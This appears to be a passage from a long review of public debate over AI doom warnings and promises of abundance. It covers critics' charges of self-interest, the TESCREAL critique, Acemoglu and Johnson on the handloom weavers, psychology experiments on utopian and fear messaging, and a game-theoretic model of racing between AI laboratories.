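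Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, doubts that Amodei takes his own warning seriously enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and Amodei said in television interviews that he agreed. Olson argues that anyone who believes this should stop work on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei answers that if careful companies do not build the technology, authoritarian states might. This is a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone, but it does not apply if its rivals stop too.

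### Fatalism, paralysis and publicity

Critics of dystopian framings fear that people who expect doom will stop trying to prevent it. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", and he shares Rudolf and Florence's concern that AI systems might learn to rebel from stories about AI rebellion. Jonas could accept Amodei's point about inevitability, because he thought people should prophesy doom in order to prevent it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also presents doom as conditional.

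The weakness of this defence is that if no disaster comes, alarmists can always say their warning prevented it. Jonas wrote that being wrong "may be their merit". A warning deserves more trust when it describes a mechanism that others can check and a sign that would show the danger had passed.

Fatalism can also affect people who reject predictions of doom. Amodei describes the arrival of powerful AI as a passage "both turbulent and inevitable", which rules out stopping it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

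People may also think a disaster avoidable and still be too frightened to act. Jonas held that fear must not grow to that point and that "hope is a condition for action". He still put fear first because he thought his own age was too inclined to hope, and he followed Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. The section on what moves people to act examines experiments on whether fear paralyses people.

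Olson's main precedent suggests it need not. In 1974 leading biologists called a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments. Most of the work resumed after scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year, and the technique soon produced human insulin for diabetics. But the biologists were mostly academics with little money at stake, while AI companies have a great deal.

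Fear can also produce too much action. Jonas considered whether an ecological crisis might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good. He also raised the possibility of pursuing a policy of fear "under the mask of the principle of hope", so that people would make sacrifices for a utopia their leaders did not believe in. Dinneen and Franzini Tibaldeo deny that he favoured tyranny. They say he presented it as another thing to fear, so that people would accept limits freely while they still could. That may have been his main purpose, but he also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Popper warned that people with a plan for paradise will crush those who stand in the way, and people convinced that extinction is near could justify doing the same. Amodei objects on practical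 grounds that calls for extreme measures without strong evidence provoke a backlash. He thinks this happened after 2023, and that by 2025 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

The objection that warnings advertise AI has become common as AI companies have needed more money. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their work as supremely important to attract investment, and distracting the public from harm that AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more carefully, granting that the risks can be real and that Coxon may be sincere. But he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars, and that describing a technology as able to end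 civilisation also implies that it can handle routine office work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes the essay as both a marketing message and a sincere call to action. Businesses want models that are reliable and easy to control, so Anthropic's safety work also helps its sales.

Serazio's own research partly conflicts with his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so the companies use paid advertising to sell convenience. Warnings might still impress investors, who want to know how powerful the technology could become. That would explain why a company issues warnings, but it would not show whether they are true. Some of the people who issue them also have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want to close the industry down, and Coxon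 gave up his job.

How much someone stands to lose from their own warning is some guide to their motives for giving it. Olson observes that the most concrete proposal in Amodei's September essay was to let outside auditors work inside AI companies, from which Anthropic would lose little, and a general slowdown might even protect its lead. Anthropic would lose far more by halting its most advanced research. Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down and also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which is hard to explain if he endorsed the warning only to raise money from a listing.

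## The case that promises of abundance serve those who make them

Self-interest can bias a hopeful forecast as easily as a warning. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims that everyone who predicts doom "is selling you something", and then promises "the most magical age in human history". Political critics of the AI industry make the same accusation about promises of abundance. They argue that, whether or not these promises come true, they already make one path look inevitable, attract money while excusing present harm, treat the public as passive recipients, and leave out who will own the machines.

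### Making one path look inevitable

People have little reason to debate a future they think will arrive whatever they decide. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied how often AI leaders present the future as inevitable. He listed 19 people who run or finance leading AI companies and found 32 of their essays, articles and book chapters. He chose two texts by each of the seven who engaged most with the subject, including Altman, Amodei, Khosla and the investor Marc Andreessen.

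"Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's term for excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. To score a text, he marked sentences that expressed the doctrine, such as those predicting a near-utopian future or calling technology the main or inevitable cause of progress. He gave each one or two points and adjusted the total for the length of the text. He then subtracted points for sentences that countered the doctrine, such as those admitting a risk or proposing a non-technological remedy.

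Predictions of utopia and claims that technology drives progress were the most common expressions of the doctrine, and ten of the 14 texts contained both. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, argued for regulating AI in 2020, but by 2025 he was warning against rules that might hold back innovation.

Pérez-Urbina cautions that, with only two texts per author, a higher score may reflect a different audience rather than a change of mind. He also scored hopeful sentences without considering whether they were justified, so a well-supported forecast can earn as many points as an advertising slogan. He did not test whether readers came away thinking the future was settled. The study is good evidence that AI leaders often combine utopia with inevitability, but not that this combination has narrowed public debate.

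### Raising money before the proof

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how promises can keep attracting money for years. Ordinary hype usually fades within a few years, when a product disappoints. He uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation in a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. He identifies nine uncertainties that sustain it. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. These uncertainties allow investors with very different hopes to back the same project.

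OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up, although researchers still disagreed about what AGI meant. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A contract needs a test that both companies can check, but this one measures what AI earns for its owners, not how it affects anyone else. Belsunces Gonçalves also points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which promises to help people take part in the economy "in the age of AI". Altman could therefore profit from both AI and a remedy for the problems it causes.

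Belsunces Gonçalves interprets public statements and does not measure their effect on investors. His comparison of AGI to nuclear fusion, which always seems to be just out of reach, is also dated, because AI has made measurable progress towards AGI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite a scale covering ten kinds of cognitive ability, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 (released in 2025) scored 57 per cent. An honest forecaster would also give vague and shifting dates for a technology that nobody fully understands. His argument applies better to the promise of universal plenty, which has neither an agreed definition nor a deadline.

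Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that talk of both paradise and extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, AI's use of energy and water, and lost jobs. Andreessen has called deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder", which makes present harms look small. But Pérez-Urbina's account of 2023 suggests the public can worry about several things at once. Press coverage of bias, misinformation and job losses grew in the same year that prominent researchers warned of catastrophe.

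### Treating the public as recipients

Most promises of abundance describe what people will get, with little about what they will decide. Pérez-Urbina finds this in a sentence from "The Intelligence Age", a 2024 essay in which Altman promises "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree" thanks to AI. Pérez-Urbina reads the sentence as meaning that humanity benefits passively from what AI does. But the wording is weak evidence for that reading, because in the next sentence Altman credits humanity with having worked out how to build AI.

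The proposals themselves are better evidence. Musk's universal high income would give people money but no say in running the machines. The citizen's dividend in *Plan A* has the same limitation, although the governments that pay it might answer to voters. Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that people fear losing agency and purpose, which medical cures would not restore. She cites a poll in which Americans seemed more hostile to new data centres than to nuclear power plants. People's stated concerns about data centres are mostly about water and electricity, so the deeper fear is Teslo's interpretation. But if she is right, promising more benefits will not win over the public.

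### The TESCREAL critique

Other critics trace the vision of utopia to its intellectual origins. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, while longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres follow ideas, people and money from these movements to the laboratories trying to build AGI.

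*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, traces the movements it names back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It argues that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. It also argues that companies use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. It recommends building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

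Some of these links are easy to confirm. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The Extropians e-mail list brought together people who later shaped the debate about superintelligence. But Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people, such as Yudkowsky, who want to ban it. Torres replies, in a comparison of effective altruists with accelerationists, that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future they imagine, but they disagree greatly about whether to build the technology now.

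Globaia's guide to the paper adds that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. The history is therefore better evidence of where the goal came from than of what motivates a particular engineer. It also cannot show that the goal is bad, since longer lives could be worth having even if eugenicists once wanted them. But it does give people a reason to ask whom AI companies mean when they promise to benefit "humanity".

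### What happened to the handloom weavers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson test the promise of shared abundance against history. They reject the idea of a "productivity bandwagon", that better machines raise everyone's wages. A firm hires another worker only if that worker adds more to its income than their wage, and automation can raise output per worker without making another worker useful. Suppose 100 people make 100 chairs a day, and a new machine lets ten people make 200. Output per worker rises from one chair to 20, but if the machine needs only ten people, the owner has no reason to hire an eleventh.

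In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) apply this argument to the English cotton industry. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand, and many former spinners became weavers. Weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. This first wave of automation therefore helped many workers, even though they had almost no political power.

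Then employers began to mechanise weaving too. A handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. In real terms, weavers' wages had fallen to about a quarter of their earlier peak. Factory pay barely rose, from 121 pence to 124. In 1820 the factories employed only 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 people still worked handlooms.

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work to say he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him.

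Weavers could do little to defend their pay. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law banned workers from bargaining together until 1824. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and troops broke up the meeting by force in what is now known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity to after about 1850. By then workers could form unions, though with many restrictions, and had won a legal limit on the working day for women and young people in textile mills. Parliament gave many working-class men in towns the vote in 1867.

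Two details complicate this account. Weavers' pay was already falling before power looms were common. In 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, so part of the fall must have come from too many people entering an easily learned trade. Wages across the economy also probably began to rise in the 1830s, long before most workers could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of the rise to new kinds of work, which began to spread with the railways. Political power helped workers claim a share of the gains, but they also needed employers to want their labour. If AI could do nearly all work, workers would lose much of the bargaining power that came from this demand, and politics would matter more than it did for the weavers.

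### Automation under other owners

AI leaders do sometimes mention ownership. Altman proposed taxing capital in 2021, and OpenAI has since suggested a public wealth fund, one of several such proposals that a later section examines. Khosla told Fortune that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). But the proposals mostly concern who receives the income. O'Neill and colleagues object that redistributing income does not create economic democracy, because it leaves wealth and the power that comes with it in the same hands.

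In 1780, cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee that the poor owned the jennies, small spinning machines that fitted into a cottage, while the rich owned the larger patent machines. Similarly, many more people can afford the hardware for an AI model that runs on a laptop than for one that needs a datacentre.

Some left-wing writers want automation to go as far as it can, but under different owners. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the belief that people must earn their living through work. They argue that these demands support one another, because workers with a basic income could refuse bad jobs, and employers would then have to raise the pay or automate the work.

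Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) is closer to Silicon Valley's vision. He expects automation, solar power, gene editing, lab-grown meat and asteroid mining to push the cost of many goods towards zero. Companies cannot profit from selling things that are nearly free, so he thinks they will use patents and monopolies to keep these goods scarce. He would instead provide housing, transport, healthcare and education as free public services and encourage worker-owned firms.

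Bastani answers the criticism that visions of abundance ignore ownership, but he relies on much the same forecast of falling costs as Altman. If costs do not fall that far, people will have much less to share under common ownership than he promises.

Changing who owns AI companies may also be harder than it looks. O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the main laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or creating an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then created a profit-making arm because it needed more money than donors would give. A public laboratory would need enough funding to avoid doing the same. It would also concentrate power in the governments that controlled it unless citizens could hold them to account.

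### Doubts about growth itself

Ecological critics doubt that anyone should want unlimited growth, whoever owns the machines. O'Neill and colleagues belong to the "post-growth" school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing higher output and aim to provide enough for everyone within ecological limits. They expect AI to make production more efficient but warn of a rebound effect, in which lower costs lead people to produce and consume more. If a factory halves the energy it uses per product but triples its output, its total energy use rises by half. If an economy doubled every year, as *Plan A* would allow, the energy and materials used per unit of output would have to halve every year to keep total use steady.

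Some critics would cap AI's resource use directly, for example by limiting the energy that datacentres may use, because a cap holds however efficient or popular AI becomes. They also doubt that more intelligence would solve climate change, since people already know how to stop burning fossil fuels and powerful interests stand in the way. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that invention is enough, but it understates how invention can make political action easier. Decades of research and manufacturing made renewable energy cheap, which has helped governments move away from fossil fuels.

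Their claim that a growth-driven economy would train AI to pursue growth as its own goal is less convincing. A model that learns to write profitable software does not thereby learn to value a larger economy. Competition between companies is the more plausible danger, as Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, shows with a thought experiment. Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved alignment, so superintelligent systems do what the market rewards, and that governments hardly interfere. In simplified form, the earnings that firms keep are

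*RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g*

where *F* is output, *wL* is wages, *iK* is payments to investors, *δK* is the cost of worn-out equipment and *g* is taxes. Firms that keep more of their earnings can grow faster and drive out the others. Competition therefore pushes down wages and taxes, which pay for people's living and public services. It eventually pushes down payments to investors as well, so even the rich lose their income. Pueyo sees some hope in this, because it gives the rich a reason to support change.

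Pueyo's result depends on leaving out the people who could prevent it. Governments can tax firms, and owners who keep control of a company can order it to pay them. But the argument shows that a technically obedient AI could still serve people badly if no one could restrain competition.

Pueyo also challenges the hope that a tiny share of a vast economy would make anyone rich. If output grows a thousandfold while a person's share of it shrinks to a hundredth of what it was, their income rises tenfold. But if land and energy remain scarce and food becomes fifty times as expensive, they can buy only a fifth as much food as before. The direction of prices for essentials therefore matters as much as the size of the economy.

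### Sincerity and truth

The claim that promises of abundance serve those who make them can mean only that the makers benefit, or that they make the promises in order to benefit. The writings of AI leaders cannot settle which is true, because a sincere believer and a cynical fundraiser could write the same essay. Pérez-Urbina says that his scores do not measure anyone's beliefs. There are also signs of sincerity. Enthusiasts were predicting abundance on e-mail lists long before there was much money in it, and Amodei stayed quiet about the benefits of AI for years partly because he did not want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet.

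Pérez-Urbina gives Amodei some credit for this restraint. He classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "Benign Techno-Optimism" because it denies that technology brings progress automatically and includes political remedies as well as technical ones. Yet he suspects that even benign optimism may protect the industry from more radical criticism. He also found that 13 of the 14 texts admitted risks, then tried to manage, justify or resolve them in a way that favoured technology. The other text, by Andreessen, admitted no risks. If executives look self-serving both when they ignore risks and when they discuss them, nothing they write could count in their favour. Pérez-Urbina's better suggestion is to compare their words with their lobbying, products and treatment of workers.

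The critics' argument applies even if the people promising abundance are completely sincere. Investors tend to fund people who promise a great deal, so an industry can end up with very optimistic leaders even if none of them is lying. *Power and Progress* describes how Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, was sure that he could dig another sea-level canal through Panama. His confidence won over thousands of small investors. The company collapsed in 1889, after about 20,000 workers had died.

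People who profit from a claim can still be right. A drug company makes money by saying that its vaccine works, and a trial can show that it does. Each part of the promise of abundance needs a similar independent test. A mill owner in 1806 could truthfully have promised that machines would make cloth cheap and Britain richer. But a handloom weaver would have been wrong to conclude that his own life would improve, because by 1820 he would have been earning less than half as much.

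## Whether hopeful or frightening visions move people to act

A promise of abundance can change what people do long before anyone knows whether it is true. Amodei thinks people need hope as well as fear, while Jonas wanted them to attend to frightening forecasts first. Both views rest on claims about motivation that psychologists can test, and their experiments suggest that either kind of vision moves people most when they can see something to do about it. A student, an investor and a president have very different options. Warnings about AI have led some people to campaign against the technology and others to found companies that build it.

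### Imagining a better society

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, tested whether imagining an ideal society makes people more active citizens. In one experiment with 201 American adults, three groups wrote about their ideal society and a fourth did not. Everyone then rated their willingness to work for social change, such as by volunteering or giving money. The three groups that wrote about an ideal society averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale, and the fourth averaged 4.34. This is a modest difference (*d* = 0.34, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). The three groups were also less satisfied with their actual society (*d* = −0.45), but no more inclined to escape into daydreams.

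Personal daydreams seem to have the opposite effect. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011), 164 female students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined everyone admiring them, while the rest questioned whether the shoes would be so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and hardly changed in the second. In another experiment, students who imagined a perfect week ahead felt less energetic than students who simply imagined the week (2.27 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). A week later, they also reported having coped less well. Kappes and Oettingen think that people who enjoy imagining a success relax as if they had already achieved it.

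These are small effects in small samples. The daydream about shoes explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in blood pressure changes. Only 40 students completed the experiment on the week ahead, and six of the 23 optimists dropped out, compared with three of the 26 others. None of the fantasies concerned society. But earlier studies that followed job-seekers, dieters and patients recovering from hip surgery also linked rosier fantasies to worse results.

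Oettingen's remedy is "mental contrasting", in which people imagine the future they want and then the obstacles in the present. Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues found in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (2005) that this makes people more committed to a goal if they expect to succeed and can help them let it go if they don't. It works for feared futures as well as desired ones. Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI is closer to this exercise than Musk's promises are, because it also lists things that could hold progress back. But a reader who thinks AI's course is out of their hands might do the exercise and reasonably conclude that there is nothing they can do.

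In a further experiment with 197 adults, Fernando and colleagues found that the order also matters. People who described an ideal society first were more willing to act than people who imagined no ideal, whether or not they went on to describe the present society. People who described the present first and the ideal second were no more willing. Fernando's team suggest that imagining an ideal society, unlike a private daydream, reminds people of the real one's faults without prompting. That would explain why utopias encouraged people while fantasies about shoes relaxed them. The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the utopia experiments measured intentions, which take no effort to state.

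Everyone in those experiments wrote their own utopia, but most people hear about AI and abundance from someone else. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues ran a study much closer to the AI case in *Greens or space invaders* (2020). They asked one group to imagine a city where computers and robots "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire" and everyone has material wealth, and another to imagine a green city with clean energy and "just enough to share". A third group described an ordinary day.

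In the larger of two experiments, with 288 American adults, people liked the robot city less than the green one (4.25 against 5.54 out of 7) and thought ordinary people would have less of a role in bringing it about (4.43 against 5.12, *d* = 0.45). Imagining the green city, but not the robot city, made people more willing to campaign and donate for the environment. This measure favours the green city, since a vision of robots would not be expected to inspire environmental campaigning. The smaller experiment, with 124 adults, used a general measure of wanting to change society. Neither city had a clear effect on average, but the more people liked the green city, the more they wanted to change society. There was no reliable link of this kind for the robot city.

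Fernando and colleagues offer three explanations: people expect technology to advance anyway, they leave it to scientists and engineers, and they may think the robot city is too distant for them to live in. Pérez-Urbina finds that AI leaders often present utopia as inevitable. If the first explanation is right, this gives listeners no reason to work towards it. That may not bother a company, which needs the public's consent and business more than its help, but it is more worrying for anyone who wants citizens to influence how AI develops.

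People may also want less than the visions offer. Fernando and colleagues cite research by Hornsey and others, who asked people in several countries how much health, freedom or technological progress an ideal life or society would have. The answers clustered at 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum.

### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have studied fear far more than utopias, mostly to find out whether alarming messages improve people's health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of *d* = 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of people who saw such a message scored above the comparison group's average.

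The messages worked better when they showed a severe danger that the audience personally faced, and when they recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, instead of a lasting habit. They also worked better with an "efficacy statement", which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. In an anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella, threats had no effect on intentions among 277 people who saw weak efficacy messages (*d* = −0.01), but a large effect among 278 who saw strong ones (*d* = 0.81).

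These results count against the idea that fear paralyses people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, and messages without efficacy statements were less effective but not harmful. An earlier and smaller meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok had found negative effects, so the question remains unsettled. Most participants also saw only one message and answered questions the same day, so someone who reads about extinction every week for years might react differently. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether the audience felt afraid.

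Warnings about superintelligence lack most of the features that made health warnings effective. A smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, but a reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who supports a treaty makes little difference alone, and a political campaign needs people to stay involved. The theory therefore predicts a weaker effect and suggests that a warning should end with one specific request, such as calling a representative about a particular bill.

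Fiction can also frighten people, and it may teach them what to do about the danger. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) gave some people passages and film clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel elite. They then asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how justified various actions are against an unjust government. The main comparison included 550 people across three experiments. Support for violent protest averaged 27 among people given the excerpts and 21 among those given nothing. For armed rebellion, the averages were 27 and 20. Opinions of peaceful civil disobedience did not change, and neither did intentions to sign petitions, volunteer or contact representatives.

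In an article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris conclude that the story's lesson about rebellion, rather than violence on screen, produced the result. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, and real news of Thai protests had little effect. They also found no sign that dystopian fiction makes people apathetic or distrustful of politicians.

Reading the same books over a longer period may have gentler effects. PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes an experiment in which some of 89 Italian pupils read the books over a school year and met to discuss key passages. The discussions may have mattered as much as the reading.

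Neither study shows how stories about dangerous AI affect people. A story about machines that escape control may have no unjust rulers to overthrow, though a story about a company that uses AI to rule would. The nearest evidence comes from work by Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, which Jones and Paris mention. It found that fiction about killer robots did not change the general public's attitude to autonomous weapons, but seemed to influence heavy consumers of science fiction. Many AI researchers grew up on science fiction, so such stories may have affected the AI industry more than voters.

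### The public and AI

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about catastrophe, while others read about AI's present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be a choice between the two.

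The sample was large, at 10,800 people by Hoes's count. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes calling the long-term danger "sci-fi doom", which hardly suggests that Hoes wanted to defend the people who warn of it. But besides diverting worry, warnings about extinction could still take up limited newspaper space and legislative time that would have gone to biased algorithms. An experiment in which people read a few headlines cannot settle whether that happens.

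If people care more about present harms, campaigners may do better to talk about those harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to produce a lasting movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and do not see themselves in the story. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and report that a message test with 1,063 people supported this approach.

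Their second and third obstacles are plausible, but research on fear gives less support to the first. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, 89 had seen a message that mentioned death. One theory predicts that such messages work less well when they ask people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, but the data did not support this prediction. The result may not apply to messages about everyone dying, since that is a different thought from one person's death from smoking.

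Several of Trippenbach's colleagues work for organisations that campaign on technology or advise campaigns, so they had a practical reason to ask which messages work. But voters who become active because they fear for their jobs will probably ask for laws about jobs, which might slow the adoption of AI in offices and do nothing about a laboratory that trains a superintelligence. A campaigner who wants a treaty on superintelligence would have to show these voters how the two dangers are connected.

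AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public, whose support they need. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 and published the results in 2025. Among experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect AI to improve how people do their jobs (73 per cent against 23). About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of experts.

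Experts know more about the technology than the public does, but they also earn their living from it and help make it. The public lacks that role in making it, much as ordinary people saw little role for themselves in the robot city. More than half of the experts and more than half of the public worried that the government would regulate AI too weakly, so the experts' optimism did not mean they wanted to avoid regulation. The interviews took place before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

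### Founders and researchers

Many AI researchers have both hopes and fears about superhuman AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, for "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024). About 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

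A survey of what people expect from AI does not show why anyone chose to work on it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, discussed his own reasons in a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, so Bostrom asked why he continued the research. Hinton said he could offer the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Eight years later he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. His vision of the future may have influenced his decision to leave far more than his decision to continue the research.

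Fear of AI has led founders to start more AI companies, since each could conclude that if someone was going to build a dangerous technology, it should be someone careful. Worry about Google's purchase of DeepMind helped bring Musk and Altman together in OpenAI. Yudkowsky's influence on Altman is another example. In 2021, Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, largely because they wanted to develop AI more safely.

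Fear of a German atomic bomb moved nuclear physicists in much the same way. In 1939 it led Leo Szilard to persuade Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt, and the United States eventually built a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat joined the project for the same reason and left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt. Most of his colleagues stayed. Fear had drawn them in too, but by then they were interested in the work itself and the project was well under way.

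Founders, unlike the adults in the psychology experiments, can act on a large scale, so a warning that leaves an ordinary reader feeling helpless can encourage a rich and confident engineer to act. This has made some safety researchers cautious about their own work. Rudolf and Florence report that some people would keep even alignment research unpublished, in case it speeds up the development of unaligned AI.

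These are biographies of a few famous people, who had strong reasons to make their motives sound good. Warnings also led less famous people to take up safety research, and led some, such as Coxon, to leave the companies. Nobody has compared researchers who encountered a hopeful vision early with similar researchers who encountered a frightening one, so any claim about which has the stronger effect is a guess.

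### How a shared promise starts a race

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future change what people do now. A well-known example is Moore's law, the forecast by Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip would double at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to treat it as a timetable. Makers of lithography machines planned for smaller components because chipmakers would want them, and chipmakers planned around those machines. Each firm had a reason to invest because it expected the others to, and the forecast came true partly because they were all working to meet it.

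Belsunces Gonçalves applies this kind of analysis to artificial general intelligence. A shared vision gives researchers, investors and suppliers an idea of what to prepare for. It also suggests that the opportunity will soon close, so investors who fear missing out commit money sooner. Vague promises last longest, because a company that promises general intelligence can change its product and keep its goal. If a company promises a new insulin and the insulin fails, it has little left to offer.

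Investors can act on a vision without believing it. Venture capitalists expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few very large successes. A 1 per cent chance of multiplying an investment a thousandfold is worth ten times the stake on average, while a 60 per cent chance of doubling it is worth only 1.2 times. An investor who thinks AGI is 99 per cent likely to disappoint could therefore still rationally put money into it. That money pays for chips and salaries, which make the vision a little more likely to come true.

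People race towards a promised future when they also believe that whoever gets there first will take nearly everything. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. Each can then expect 49. If only one hurries, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and the risk of catastrophe to 10 per cent, so it can expect 72 and its careful rival 18. If both hurry, their chances are even again, but the risk is 20 per cent and each can expect 40. Each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up worse off than if they had both been careful.

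If the loser gets 80 instead of nothing and everything else stays the same, neither laboratory has a reason to hurry. When both are careful, each can expect about 88, while one that hurried alone could expect only about 86. If its rival hurries, a laboratory can expect about 76 by being careful and about 72 by hurrying too.

The effect of a vision of AI on the race therefore depends on what it implies about sharing. Second place looks comfortable if AI will make goods cheap for everybody, which was Drexler's argument for a safe agreement, but it looks like defeat if the winner gets a machine that makes every later invention or gives one country lasting military superiority. Warnings can also make second place look like defeat, since ambitious people who hear that AI could be powerful enough to conquer the world learn how much there is to win.

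There has already been one race of this kind in AI. In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand speech. The plan alarmed other governments. Within about a year Britain had begun its Alvey programme and the American military had begun its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over the following decade. Japan's project ended without reaching its most ambitious goals, but the announcement had been enough to make its rivals act, although they also had military and commercial reasons to spend the money.

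### Officials

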